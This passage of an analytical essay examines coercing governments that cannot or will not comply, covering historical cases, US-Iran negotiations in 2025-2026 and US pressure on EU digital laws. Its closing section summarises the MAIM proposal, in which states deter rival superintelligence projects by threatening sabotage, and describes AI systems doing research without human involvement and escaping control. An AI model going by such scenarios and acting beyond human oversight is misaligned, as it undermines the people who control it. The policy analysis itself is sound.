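The government's share of the damage from violations also matters. In the last row, that share is 40 percent. If it were 60 percent, the government would spend more on enforcement, and the foreign state could demand 50 and get it without a war. Wolford and Rider contrast two historical cases. In the eleventh century, smuggling across the border between China's Song dynasty and the Khitan Liao empire deprived both courts of tax revenue, so both had some reason to stop it. In 1914, the Serbian nationalists who crossed into Austrian Bosnia mostly harmed Austria-Hungary. Technology demands often resemble the second case, because the foreign government fears the product and the host earns money from it.

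The main example of war is the American expedition into Mexico. In March 1916 the rebel leader Pancho Villa raided Columbus, New Mexico. The Mexican president, Venustiano Carranza, was also Villa's enemy, but he was fighting other rebels in the south, and his army was badly supplied and often disobeyed him. Five days after the raid, American troops crossed the border and began to break up Villa's forces. A joint commission met for four months and achieved nothing. The American secretary of war said openly that experience gave no reason to rely on Mexican cooperation. President Wilson decided to withdraw in January 1917, once the raids had stopped and Carranza's troops had shown they could fight Villa's men near the border.

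The United States had no use for a promise that Carranza could not keep, so it did the work itself, using brute force rather than coercion, which is the model's point. The case fits the theory well, but Wolford and Rider judged in hindsight how costly enforcement and violations were, so the case illustrates the model more than it tests it.

The withdrawal of Soviet troops from East Germany is their example of subsidised enforcement. By 1990 Mikhail Gorbachev was prepared to agree to a phased withdrawal, but his army might not obey. The soldiers were poorly fed, many were selling their equipment, and they stood to lose their savings when East Germany adopted the West German mark. West Germany let them exchange their savings at two East German marks to one West German mark. It also paid just over a billion marks towards housing them in the second half of 1990 and another 12 billion for new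 homes in the Soviet Union, and the troops withdrew.

The payments clearly mattered, but the case fits the model less neatly than the Mexican one because most of the money made the soldiers more willing to leave, rather than helping Moscow punish them if they stayed. Wolford and Rider argue that the concessions left Moscow with resources to enforce the agreement if necessary, but they admit that it is hard to observe whether any resources went directly to enforcement. They also say that enforcement would not be a problem if a government could buy off its subjects at no cost. West Germany came fairly close to doing that, which suggests that a coercer should find out whether it can pay the people who have to comply before it threatens their government.

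### Israel and the states on its borders

Both models assume that the foreign state understands the other government's weakness. *Triadic Coercion* (Pearlman and Atzili, 2018) argues that Israel often did not, based on seventy years of its using force against neighbouring states to make them stop armed groups on their soil. Pearlman and Atzili began the work after the 2006 war in Lebanon, wondering why anyone would expect bombing a state known to be weak to make it stop a strong armed group.

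They argue that triadic coercion works only against a host whose regime is reasonably strong, even though a coercer normally prefers a weak opponent. By strength they mean cohesion and capacity. The regime's decision-making must be unified enough for it to recognise that stopping the attacks is in the country's interest, and it needs the skills and domestic authority to act even when that is unpopular. A review in South Asian Voices lists the components of regime strength as institutional competence, political legitimacy at home, and control of territory.

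Atzili told the political scientist Stacie Goddard in April 2024 that triadic coercion needs more than the strength, resolve and clear demands that all coercion requires. The host government must also be able to control its territory and be secure enough to put the country's interests ahead of its own survival.

Egypt is the clearest case because its government at first could not stop raids on Israel but later did. After 1949, Palestinians crossed into Israel from Egyptian-held Gaza, sometimes to attack soldiers or civilians, and Israel struck Egyptian targets in return. King Farouk and the officers who overthrew him in 1952 did not want these raids, but they lacked the police and the authority in Gaza to stop them. After the Suez war of 1956, Gamal Abdel Nasser was far more secure, and he carried out sweeping domestic reforms. For the next decade, Egypt effectively closed the Gaza border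 to attacks on Israel.

The early failures are good evidence that capacity matters, since Pearlman and Atzili believe that both regimes were willing to comply. The later success is harder to interpret because Egypt's greater capacity was not the only change. Pearlman and Atzili themselves point out that Israel's performance in the 1956 war gave Nasser a stronger reason to avoid another. United Nations peacekeepers also patrolled the border during the same decade, from 1957 until Nasser expelled them in 1967.

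Syria's government seems to have been unwilling to restrain Palestinian guerrillas because it was weak. The country had a series of coups in the 1950s, and the Baath Party seized power in 1963. As Pearlman (2019) explains in a post about the book, rival Baath leaders then competed with one another by giving the guerrillas more support and freedom than any earlier Syrian government had. Israel responded to the guerrillas' attacks with heavy strikes and told Syria to "take responsibility" for the border. The strikes failed because the same factional struggle made it too risky for any faction to turn against the guerrillas.

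The book's *Preface and Acknowledgments* describes this as a general pattern. Host regimes claimed to support armed struggle against Israel on principle, but their dealings with the groups depended more on their own political survival. Only cohesive and capable regimes could decide that the national interest required control and then impose it.

During the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, Israel demanded that the Palestinian Authority stop attacks from the areas it governed. Israel also bombed the Authority's police stations and security offices, and in 2002 its troops reoccupied most of the cities in the West Bank. In terms of the rule above, each strike was meant to make the threat heavier, but it also made an honest attempt to comply less likely to succeed, because it reduced whatever chance the Authority had of controlling Hamas and the other armed groups.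 Wolford and Rider cite David Carter's term for this problem, the "compellence dilemma", in which force meant to bring about a local crackdown makes later crackdowns less effective.

According to Pearlman and Atzili, on 9 August 2006, four weeks into Israel's war with Hezbollah, the Israeli chief of staff, Dan Halutz, proposed cutting Lebanon's electricity and fuel in steps until there was none left. He said he knew of no stronger signal to Lebanon to take responsibility. When a minister asked whether the Lebanese government could stop Hezbollah even if it wanted to, Halutz reportedly replied that this was "not my business".

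Other decisions were just as indiscriminate. Nabih Berri, the speaker of Lebanon's parliament, leads Amal, a Shiite movement that competed with Hezbollah. He reportedly made a secret offer to stay neutral if Israel left Amal alone, but Israel attacked it anyway on 14 July. Pearlman and Atzili attribute this to strategic culture, meaning inherited beliefs that made punishing the host seem right whether or not it worked. They found no sign that anyone had weighed the likely benefits and drawbacks. Hezbollah had killed about four Israelis a year since 2000, and the war killed 165, roughly as many as would have died in forty years at that rate, though they accept that the rate might have changed.

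The Israel-Lebanon border was mostly quiet from the end of the 2006 war until October 2023, which Israel could fairly count as a success of the war. But if the war deterred anyone, it deterred Hezbollah directly, and the Lebanese government did not disarm the group in those seventeen years.

*Re-conceptualizing triangular coercion in International Relations* (2023) argues that pressure on a third party works if the third party has leverage over the target, even if it does not govern the place where the problem arises. Israel failed to make Lebanon restrain Hezbollah in the 1990s because Lebanon had no leverage over the group. Nazi Germany succeeded against Czechoslovakia in 1938 by pressing Britain and France, on which Czechoslovakia's security depended, and the Soviet Union succeeded in 1973 when it made the United States restrain Israel. The same test would apply to a state that hosts AI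 companies. Such a state might control them through licences, electricity or public contracts.

### Whether strength is inferred from the outcome

The theory would be circular if we judged a regime strong or weak by whether it controlled an armed group, because then no case could disprove it. Pearlman and Atzili's measure partly avoids this problem because coups, the reach of the police and control of territory can all be observed before anyone makes a threat. Syria's instability in the 1950s, for example, is clear without knowing what happened on its border. The political part of the measure is more vulnerable to circularity, because it is hard to tell in advance whether a regime can put the country's interests above its own survival, and very easy to infer the answer from what happened.

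According to the South Asian Voices review, Pearlman and Atzili argue that Indian pressure on Pakistan failed in 2001 and 2008 because the Pakistani regime was weak. In their account, the state banned militant groups while parts of it, including the intelligence services, kept helping them. The reviewer contrasts this with the 1980s, when Pakistan's Inter-Services Intelligence supported Sikh separatists in the Indian state of Punjab. India set up covert teams to strike targets inside Pakistan, and the heads of the two intelligence services eventually agreed to stop. The reviewer attributes the agreement to the strength of Pakistan's military ruler, Zia-ul-Haq, and cites a declassified CIA study that found his opposition disorganised and the army behind him.

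The CIA study is the right sort of evidence, because it doesn't depend on the outcome in Punjab. But Pakistan also had a military ruler in 2001, General Pervez Musharraf, who had taken power in a coup two years earlier and remained president until 2008. The main sign that his regime was weak is that the intelligence services kept helping militants, which is what the theory is supposed to explain. Many Indian officials would say that Pakistan could have stopped them and only pretended otherwise. Nothing in the review rules this out.

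Fraiman argues in *Not in your backyard* (2014) that a host's response depends on how willing it is to act against the group. That willingness depends on what the host would lose by acting, given the group's role in its foreign policy and domestic politics. A group may be useful against a neighbour, or so well established at home that moving against it would start a long conflict. Fraiman examines Israeli pressure on Jordan over Palestinian guerrillas, and Turkish pressure on Syria and Iraqi Kurdistan over the PKK, the Kurdish armed movement. She reports strong support for the theory in all three cases.

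These explanations concern different terms in the rule. Pearlman and Atzili argue that coercion fails because the host is too unlikely to succeed, and Fraiman argues that it fails because the host has too much to lose by trying. A refusal alone fits either explanation. To tell them apart, we would need hosts that were willing but weak, or strong but unwilling. Egypt before 1956 was willing but weak, and its case supports Pearlman and Atzili. Hosts that everyone agrees were strong but unwilling are much harder to find, partly because an unwilling government has good reason to claim that it is weak. The safest conclusion is that very low capacity is enough to make a demand fail, and that above some modest level of capacity, willingness explains the outcome at least as well as capacity does.

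### Whether pressure can build capacity

The discussion so far has treated a government's capacity to comply as either fixed or reduced by attack. Pressure might also increase that capacity, if a threatened government hires the inspectors and passes the laws it should already have had.

The best example is Bhutan, described in the South Asian Voices review. In the 1990s separatist groups from India's north-east moved their camps into Bhutan, whose government ignored them and probably could not have removed them. From 1999 India made clear that their presence was unacceptable. Bhutan strengthened its army, with Indian training, and in December 2003 drove the groups out in its first military operation in 140 years.

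India applied only mild pressure, without force or sanctions, although Bhutan depended on India economically and knew that India might act alone. The militants had also begun to threaten Bhutan's own stability, so its government had a new reason to act. India waited four years and avoided embarrassing the king, an approach that a coercer with a 30-day deadline could not have taken.

Lebanon is a more recent and more violent case. The Middle East Institute's advocacy paper *A Strategy to Win in Lebanon* (July 2026) reported that the Lebanese government had outlawed Hezbollah's military activities and was negotiating peace with Israel. Both steps would have been very unlikely in 2006, although outlawing a militia's activities is much easier than disarming it. Israel had severely damaged Hezbollah itself in the war that ended with the ceasefire of November 2024, so these steps were not a late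 success for Halutz's method. The war left the government stronger relative to Hezbollah, much as Carranza became stronger relative to Villa after American troops scattered Villa's men.

These cases suggest that pressure raises capacity when the coercer helps the host government or weakens the group that government has to control. They include no good example of a coercer making a government capable by bombing that government's institutions.

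### Whether the coercer can pay

If a government cannot afford enforcement, the coercer could pay for it. The United States has often tried this against terrorism, with very uneven results. Political Violence at a Glance's *Security Aid and the Counterterrorism Racket* (2015) compares Indonesia, where the government had almost eliminated the threat of international terrorism, with Yemen. American aid to Yemen rose sharply after the attack on the USS *Cole* in 2000 and paid for a new paramilitary force, yet by 2015 al-Qaeda's local branch controlled nearly all of the country's southern half.

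Bapat (2011), in *Transnational Terrorism, US Military Aid, and the Incentive to Misrepresent*, explains why such aid can fail even when the host government is capable. If the United States pays a government to fight terrorists and stops paying once they are gone, the government has little reason to finish the job. This is another case of pretended inability, but here the government is paid for it. *Paying Them to Hate US* (2020), a study of 173 countries from 1968 to 2014, found that American military aid increased the likelihood of anti-American terrorism from the countries that received it. The study tries to separate the effect of the aid from the tendency to send it to dangerous places, but it measures attacks on Americans, so it would not show whether recipients suppressed other violence.

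A host may also refuse the money. In September 2025 the American envoy Tom Barrack proposed a special zone in Lebanon, intended to bring prosperity and replace Hezbollah's patronage of its supporters. The Lebanese state adamantly opposed the plan, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), because it thought the zone would divide the country and could provoke retaliation from elsewhere in the region. If a payment makes a weak government look like a foreign agent, the government may lose more authority than it gains.

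West Germany's payments to the Soviet army avoided Bapat's problem because they rewarded departure. The homes they funded were in the Soviet Union, so soldiers had to leave Germany to live in them, and anyone could see whether the barracks were empty. In Yemen, the payments continued as long as the threat did, and outsiders could not easily judge how hard the government was trying. A coercer that wants to subsidise enforcement should therefore pay for results it can see and promise that some of the money will continue after the problem is solved.

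The coercer should also consider what its money changes. Take the target with a 25 percent chance of success, which refuses because trying costs 20 and the threat gives the coercer leverage of only 17.5. If the coercer pays half the cost, the target tries but fails three times out of four. If the coercer instead provides training and equipment that raise the chance of success to 60 percent, its leverage rises to 42, so the target tries at its own expense and succeeds more often than not.

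## When no one can commit the other side

A government lacks authority to commit when its agencies could carry out a demand promptly but its leaders cannot get one another to accept it. For example, a president might control every centrifuge in the country through an agency that obeys orders, yet lose office if he ordered it to switch them off. Training and equipment can help a government that is willing to comply but too weak to do so, but they do not solve this problem.

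A government's authority to commit affects a coercer's leverage in much the same way as its capacity to comply, which multiplies leverage by the chance that an honest attempt to comply succeeds. Suppose a threat gives a coercer leverage of 63 over a government that can guarantee it will keep a deal. If the government's domestic rivals instead have a 70 percent chance of overturning any deal, and the coercer treats a broken deal like a refusal, the coercer's leverage falls to about 19.

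A coercer can often build the target's capacity by supplying money and equipment, but authority depends largely on the terms. A minister can more easily defend a concession at home if it is small or has brought relief. Assurance gives the target a reason to accept, and if relief arrives, it also helps whoever accepted win the argument against rivals.

### Two-level games

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a game on two levels. Negotiators reach a tentative agreement, and each then has to get it accepted at home by a legislature, an army, a ruling party or whoever else can block it. A government's "win-set" is Putnam's term for all the agreements that would be accepted at home. Two governments can make a lasting deal only where their win-sets overlap.

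Putnam also distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a deal because it gains by doing so, from involuntary defection, in which the negotiator wants to keep the deal but others at home block it. President Wilson signed the Treaty of Versailles in June 1919, but the Senate rejected it. The final vote, in March 1920, was 49 to 35 in favour, seven short of the required two-thirds. France had dropped its demand to detach the Rhineland from Germany partly in return for an American promise to defend France, but the Senate never approved that promise either.

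Other governments often can't tell whether a state broke a deal by choice or because it was unable to keep it. A leader who never meant to comply can blame parliament, and a government can blame rebels it could in fact control. A coercer that punishes every broken deal the same way may ruin politicians who tried to keep one.

Division at home can also make agreement easier. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise to world levels. In each country, some officials already wanted the change but had been losing the argument. Putnam concluded that foreign pressure was necessary to change the policies but would not have been enough without those domestic supporters. A coercer facing a divided government should therefore find out whether a faction in that government already wants what the coercer is demanding.

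### When tied hands help the target

In the theory of costly signals, a coercer ties its hands to make a threat believable. Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that the party resisting a demand can also gain from having its hands tied. If a negotiator visibly cannot concede more, the other side must accept less or go without an agreement.

Suppose a coercer demands that a government open 40 data centres to inspectors, and both sides know that the government's parliament will approve no more than 15. If the coercer would rather have 15 inspections than carry out its threat and have none, it should accept 15. But if parliament would approve only 2, and the coercer would rather carry out its threat than accept fewer than 10, parliament's limit leads to punishment. In Putnam's terms, a smaller win-set, the range of agreements that parliament would approve, gets a government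 a better deal only while it still overlaps with the other side's.

The coercer also has to believe in the constraint, and every negotiator has a reason to exaggerate it. *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993) tested Putnam's ideas through a collection of case studies. In its conclusion, Peter Evans found that leaders seldom tied their hands on purpose and seldom gained much when they did, partly because they preferred to keep their freedom to bargain.

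If a parliament will approve 15 inspections, the coercer can demand 15. If a government's cabinet, army and council of clerics might each reject any number, reducing the demand may help a little, but the coercer cannot know which reduction would be enough. Schelling's argument applies to a government with a known limit, and is of little help when nobody knows who decides.

### When pressure unites a target

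Coercers sometimes hope to turn a country's citizens against their leader. *Optimal Compellence* examines when this should work, using a model with a coercer, a leader and a representative citizen of the leader's country. The coercer may be benevolent, in which case cooperation would bring peace, or hostile, in which case cooperation would endanger the country. The leader knows which is true, but the citizen does not. The leader also gains privately from defiance, such as through prestige, and so may defy even a benevolent coercer. The citizen either trusts the leader's judgement or joins an uprising, which would lead to cooperation if it succeeded.

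The coercer can use targeted or comprehensive measures. Targeted measures, such as freezing the elite's assets, make defiance less attractive to the leader. This brings the leader's interests closer to the citizen's, so the citizen has more reason to trust the leader and less reason to revolt. Comprehensive measures, such as a trade embargo, hurt the whole population and are meant to provoke an uprising. They work only if the citizen still suspects the leader of acting selfishly.

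The coercer's best policy is therefore either the harshest targeted measures with no comprehensive ones, or the harshest comprehensive measures with only mild targeted ones. Using both at full strength is a mistake because the targeted measures rally citizens behind the leader the comprehensive measures were supposed to turn them against. Targeted measures tend to be better against highly authoritarian governments because an uprising against them is unlikely to succeed.

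The paper illustrates this with the German bombing of London in 1940. The bombs first fell heavily on the working-class East End, and the politician Harold Nicolson wrote in his diary of bitterness there and of a report that people had booed the King and Queen. A colleague told him there might have been a revolution if the Germans had had the sense not to bomb west of London Bridge. But the Germans also bombed richer districts and Buckingham Palace, and the royal family won public sympathy by refusing to leave London.

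The model has two limits that matter for Iran. It has only one leader, so it cannot show how pressure affects rival factions within a government. It also assumes that the harm stops once the leader cooperates. The paper lists assassination among targeted measures, but a coercer cannot offer to spare a leader it has already killed. The killing can influence only the successors, who must judge whether cooperation would protect them.

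### American demands on Iran, 2025 to 2026

In March 2025 President Trump wrote to Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, and gave Iran 60 days to reach a nuclear agreement. Talks began on 12 April. On 13 June, just after the 60 days ran out, Israel attacked Iran, and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

When talks resumed in February 2026, American officials wanted Iran to stop making nuclear fuel, restrict the range of its missiles, end its support for armed groups abroad, and account for highly enriched uranium missing since the strikes, according to PBS's *U.S. restarts nuclear diplomacy with Iran amid escalating threats*. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, to about 3 to 5 percent for most power reactors and usually about 90 percent for nuclear weapons.

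At the last round of talks before the war, on 26 February, American negotiators demanded that Iran dismantle its plants at Fordow, Isfahan and Natanz, hand its remaining enriched uranium to the United States, and accept terms that would never expire. *In Iran Talks, U.S. Brings Tough Demands, Growing Military Presence* (Faucon, Ward and Holliday, 2026) reported that Iran refused to send its uranium abroad or accept permanent limits. Iran offered instead to pause enrichment for some years or reduce it to 1.5 percent.

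Officials who knew the Iranian proposal told the Arms Control Association, an American research group, that after the pause Iran would enrich only to fuel certain planned research reactors, would not accumulate enriched uranium gas, and would accept broad inspections. The association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* adds that the American side's poor grasp of Iran's positions probably contributed to Trump's belief that Iran was not negotiating seriously.

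On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and an Israeli strike killed Khamenei. Clerics chose his son Mojtaba as supreme leader within ten days. In March another Israeli strike killed Ali Larijani, who ran the Supreme National Security Council and had joined the talks that winter. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping. On 7 April Trump gave Iran until that night to make a deal and threatened to destroy its civilisation. The United States and Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire before the deadline passed. Talks on a settlement failed days later, and the US Navy began to blockade Iranian ports.

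On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum to end the war. It required much less of Iran than the February demands had (Davenport, 2026, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*). Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium on site under international supervision, and the two sides would settle the future of enrichment within 60 days, extendable if both agreed. By then Trump had suggested he would accept a 15-year suspension of enrichment instead of a permanent ban. Iran wanted a shorter suspension and wanted to keep the diluted uranium, but Trump apparently still wanted it shipped abroad.

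The memorandum also reopened the strait. In return, the United States promised to end all its sanctions on Iran and to issue waivers so that Iran could sell oil. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026), however, reported that American officials said the draft would waive sanctions but not permanently end them.

Two weeks after the announcement, the United States accused Iran of sending drones against two ships in the strait, and retaliated. The ceasefire collapsed in July, and the 60-day limit passed on 17 August without a deal. By the end of the month, the two governments were not talking and the United States was adding sanctions, according to the House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026).

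Diplomacy revived in November. Salem (2026), in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, describes Trump as more open to it after his party's heavy midterm losses. On 10 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relaying Al Arabiya, reported that Qatar and Pakistan had proposed capping Iranian enrichment at 3.67 percent. Its article, *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026), suggested an agreement might be close. The next day, RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reported that Mohsen Rezaei, the new head of the Supreme National Security Council, had again ruled out sending Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium abroad. By 21 November the talks had stalled over that stockpile, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026).

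On 30 November Rezaei said the strait would stay closed until Washington accepted seven conditions, including an end to fighting across the region, the release of frozen Iranian assets, and the lifting of the blockade. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi was slightly more flexible. In remarks published on 6 December, he said the United States could either meet Iran's demands or take confidence-building steps that would let the two sides discuss them, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026).

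### Whether anyone in Tehran can accept terms

Dougherty (2026), in *The Lack of Real Authority in Iran*, relays a popular argument from the columnist Thomas Friedman that Iran has not settled because the strike on Khamenei left nobody who could ensure Iran kept a deal.

Some evidence supports the view that no one could commit Iran to a deal. Mojtaba Khamenei has not appeared in public since his father's death, and The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian leadership divided as hard-liners sabotage negotiations* reported in September that many people doubted the written messages issued in his name. Parliament speaker Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf led the negotiations, and both he and Pezeshkian wanted a deal. The ultra-hardline Paydari movement opposed any talks. ABC News' *Iran's leaders show a united front over the war* (2026) reported that both camps claimed the new leader's support.

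The quarrel was unusually public. State television cut off a live interview with Ghalibaf on 30 June as he discussed the talks, and later cut away from a speech by Pezeshkian seconds after he said the elder Khamenei had approved new negotiations before his death. RFE/RL's *Is The Deal With Washington Fracturing Iran's Elite Consensus?* treats a rogue statement by senior clerics as another sign of the split. At Khamenei's funeral in July, mourners shouted "death to the compromiser" at the president. *Iran's hardliners warn of a 'coup' as US truce comes under pressure* (Salem, 2026) reports that hardliners also warned of a coup.

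But Iran's leaders accepted terms twice within four months of the killing. Twelve of the 13 members of the Supreme National Security Council approved the April ceasefire, including senior figures in the military and the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful armed force. In June Mojtaba Khamenei announced that he had permitted the memorandum despite having a "different view" of what it should contain. Perhaps he wanted to be able to disown it later, but officials signed it. Analysts quoted that month in eNCA's *'Pragmatists' vs 'hardliners'* (2026) thought opponents of the talks were too weak to stop them. The general who commands the Guards' foreign operations publicly praised the negotiators.

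This is good evidence that someone could accept a ceasefire and a preliminary deal, but weaker evidence that anyone could have made Iran honour a final deal, which would have required much larger concessions. The drone attacks in the strait might have helped settle this, but it isn't clear who ordered them. If Guards commanders acted against the government's wishes, the attacks were a case of involuntary defection, but if Iran's leaders ordered the attacks to keep control of the strait, they chose to break the agreement.

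Authority also seems to have become more concentrated since the summer. In *Tehran Games*, Azizi (2026) argues that Mojtaba Khamenei is consolidating power and that he chose a representative on matters of war and peace when he appointed Rezaei in August. If so, the United States now faces someone better able to commit Iran but less willing to accept American terms.

### Other reasons for the deadlock

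Iran's leaders may simply agree that they should resist. According to Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, by August they had "no serious division" over how to respond to the United States, although they still disagreed about what the war should achieve. The Paydari wanted total victory, while Ghalibaf's camp saw military pressure as a way to get a better deal. The Atlantic Council's *Why Iran has not folded yet* (2026) traces the leaders' determination to their experience of the Iran-Iraq war in the 1980s.

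They may also doubt that the United States would keep its side of a deal, and the June memorandum gave them new reason to. Batmanghelidj (2026), in *Iran's Leaders Now Doubt a Peace Deal Is Possible*, notes that after signing it the United States released no Iranian assets and withdrew the oil waiver without ever fully implementing it. He had debated Majid Shakeri, an Iranian analyst who had been on the negotiating team, and found that Shakeri and other Iranians he spoke to no longer believed any agreement with the Trump administration was possible.

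Or they may expect better terms later. Dougherty gives this expectation as the second obstacle to a settlement, alongside the lack of authority. Closing the strait puts pressure on many governments besides the American one, because a fifth of the world's traded oil and gas passed through it before the war. The Atlantic Council piece, however, argues that delay does not favor Iran, and the blockade is limiting its oil exports.

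These explanations are compatible, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Nobody can commit Iran | Officials accept terms and relief arrives, but another Iranian body still breaks the deal |
| The leaders agree on resisting | Rival factions set the same limits in private and keep to them even when relief is secure |
| They distrust American promises | Iran accepts terms it had refused once relief comes first or becomes hard to reverse |
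| They expect to gain by waiting | Iran asks for more as its position improves, and settles when delay starts to hurt it more |

The dispute over the stockpile is probably the most informative part of the record. Iran refused to send its enriched uranium abroad on 26 February, while the elder Khamenei was alive and plainly in charge, so his death cannot have caused the refusal, which continued into November. The refusal is not a fixed principle either, since Iran shipped nearly all of its enriched uranium abroad under the 2015 agreement, when it expected substantial sanctions relief. That pattern fits distrust better than a lack of authority, though Iran may also value the stockpile more now that two countries have bombed it twice.

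The events of the summer don't show whether Iran refused because its negotiators lacked authority or because they distrusted the United States, since both sides failed to deliver. If the United States had released the money and Iranian forces had still attacked ships against the negotiators' wishes, that would be strong evidence that the negotiators lacked authority. A coercer could test this better by placing frozen assets with a third country, which would release them in stages as inspectors confirmed that Iran had diluted its uranium. If Iran's negotiators agreed and others then prevented the dilution, distrust would be a poor explanation. Until someone tries this, the dispute among Iran's leaders explains the mixed signals and interrupted broadcasts better than it explains the refusal.

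### How the coercer may have caused the division

To the extent that Iran lacks someone who can accept terms, the United States and Israel are partly responsible. They killed the official whose approval had settled such questions, and then a senior participant in the talks. The International Crisis Group, quoted by eNCA, described Iran's leadership system as "profoundly disrupted" by these killings and by constant fear of more. A supreme leader who communicates only through notes and deputies finds it harder to show that an order is his, or to silence a general who claims to know what he really thinks. Israel made a similar mistake when it bombed the police stations that the Palestinian Authority needed to control armed groups.

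The measures also look poorly combined by the logic of *Optimal Compellence*, because the strikes hurt the leadership as severely as possible while the blockade hurt the whole population. Iran had large protests in January 2026, but the ultra-hardliners used the funeral and nightly rallies to build opposition to compromise. This fits the model but does not confirm it, because crowds at government-organised events are poor evidence of public opinion.

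A serious counterargument is that Iran's factions existed before the war and the elder Khamenei had himself blocked many compromises. A Yale lecturer told AFP in June that the new leaders were less ideological than he had been, and Vice President JD Vance said at the time that Iran's pragmatists were winning. The June memorandum gives this view some support. But the pragmatists then had no released assets or lasting oil sales to point to, and the following weeks went as the earlier point about assurance would lead one to expect. By 4 July, Ynet's *Conservatives vs. conservatives* (2026), summarising a New York Times report, was describing an open struggle between the camps.

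The United States also had trouble committing its own side. The memorandum covered the two countries "and their allies", but Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said it did not bind Israel and Israeli troops would stay in southern Lebanon. Trump could waive sanctions by himself, but only Congress could repeal those written into law. Even an Iranian official who had full authority and wanted a deal would have had to consider whether anyone could guarantee it in Washington and Jerusalem.

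### American threats against European digital rules

The United States has also pressed the European Union, without violence, to change laws that no single European official can change. The Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to deal with illegal content and other risks. The Digital Markets Act restricts how the biggest platforms treat competitors and users. The AI Act sets rules for AI systems according to the risk they pose. American officials say that European digital rules discriminate against American companies.

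The threats were frequent but seldom precise. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum that raised the prospect of tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and regulations. That August he threatened "substantial" new tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries that kept such rules. In November Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in Europe's digital rules. In December the US trade representative's office named nine European companies, including SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral, as examples of firms that could face new fees or restrictions. After the Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's tariffs in February 2026, the same office said that new trade investigations would cover discrimination against American technology companies.

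The European Commission, the EU's executive, has to propose any change to an EU law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, both have to approve it. Council approval usually requires 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The Commission's president can promise to propose a weaker law but cannot promise that it will pass.

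The EU's situation is much closer to Schelling's tied hands than to Tehran. Everyone knows which votes are needed to amend the digital laws, and an amendment that passes binds all 27 countries. European negotiators could therefore credibly say that they had no power to trade those laws away, and offer something else. In a joint statement on trade in August 2025, the EU confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which would make large platforms pay telecoms companies for carrying their traffic. Both sides also promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", a phrase vague enough for each to interpret as it liked. The Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act stayed in force.

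In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, most of which were due to apply from August 2026. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026 to delay many of these rules until December 2027. They also agreed to ban AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, a ban that no American negotiator had demanded.

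American pressure may have helped, but European companies had asked for a delay in 2025, the technical standards that firms needed were late, and the Commission had already made cutting regulation a priority. The episode looks rather like the Bonn summit, with foreign pressure for a change that an increasingly influential domestic group also wanted, so it is poor evidence that tariffs alone can make the EU rewrite a law.

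Canada gave way much faster. On 27 June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over its digital services tax, and two days later the government announced it would rescind the tax. The demand concerned one tax, and the cabinet could stop collecting it while it waited for parliament to repeal the law. Canada also sends about three-quarters of its exports to the United States, so its quick decision reflects its greater vulnerability as well as the cabinet's clearer authority to comply.

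The Commission has more freedom over enforcement than over legislation, because it investigates and fines the largest platforms itself. In September 2025 it reportedly delayed a competition fine against Google after its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected. It imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later, and in December it fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. A coercer that wanted a quick concession would do better to ask for a slower investigation or a smaller fine than for a new law. The Commission could make such a concession quietly, but it would be easier to reverse than a law, and the Parliament or a rival company could challenge it if the reason became public.

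## Threats meant to make a state restrain its AI developers

The United States has pressed the European Union to regulate technology companies less. A government that feared what a rival's AI companies were building might instead threaten the rival unless it restrained them. The best-known account of such threats is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rival states would deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

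### How MAIM is meant to work

The concern behind such threats is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A rival that built and controlled one might develop weapons that nobody could resist. If the rival lost control of it, every country would be in danger. Other states therefore have reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the most likely route to superintelligence is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. It gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year, and a lead of a few months could become overwhelming.

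A frightened state could respond in many ways, from spying and hidden sabotage to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and, at the extreme, wider hostilities. Hendrycks and his co-authors think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also think MAIM already describes the situation between the great powers, because large AI projects are easy to disrupt and hard to protect. But they want governments to make it more stable, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences so that neither could escape nuclear retaliation. They propose several measures:

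- Governments would explain in advance how their responses might escalate, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war.
- They would agree not to fortify AI data centres, because a rival could take fortification as preparation for a bid for dominance.
- They would build the largest data centres far from cities.
- They would keep advanced chips away from terrorists and small hostile states, which are harder to deter.
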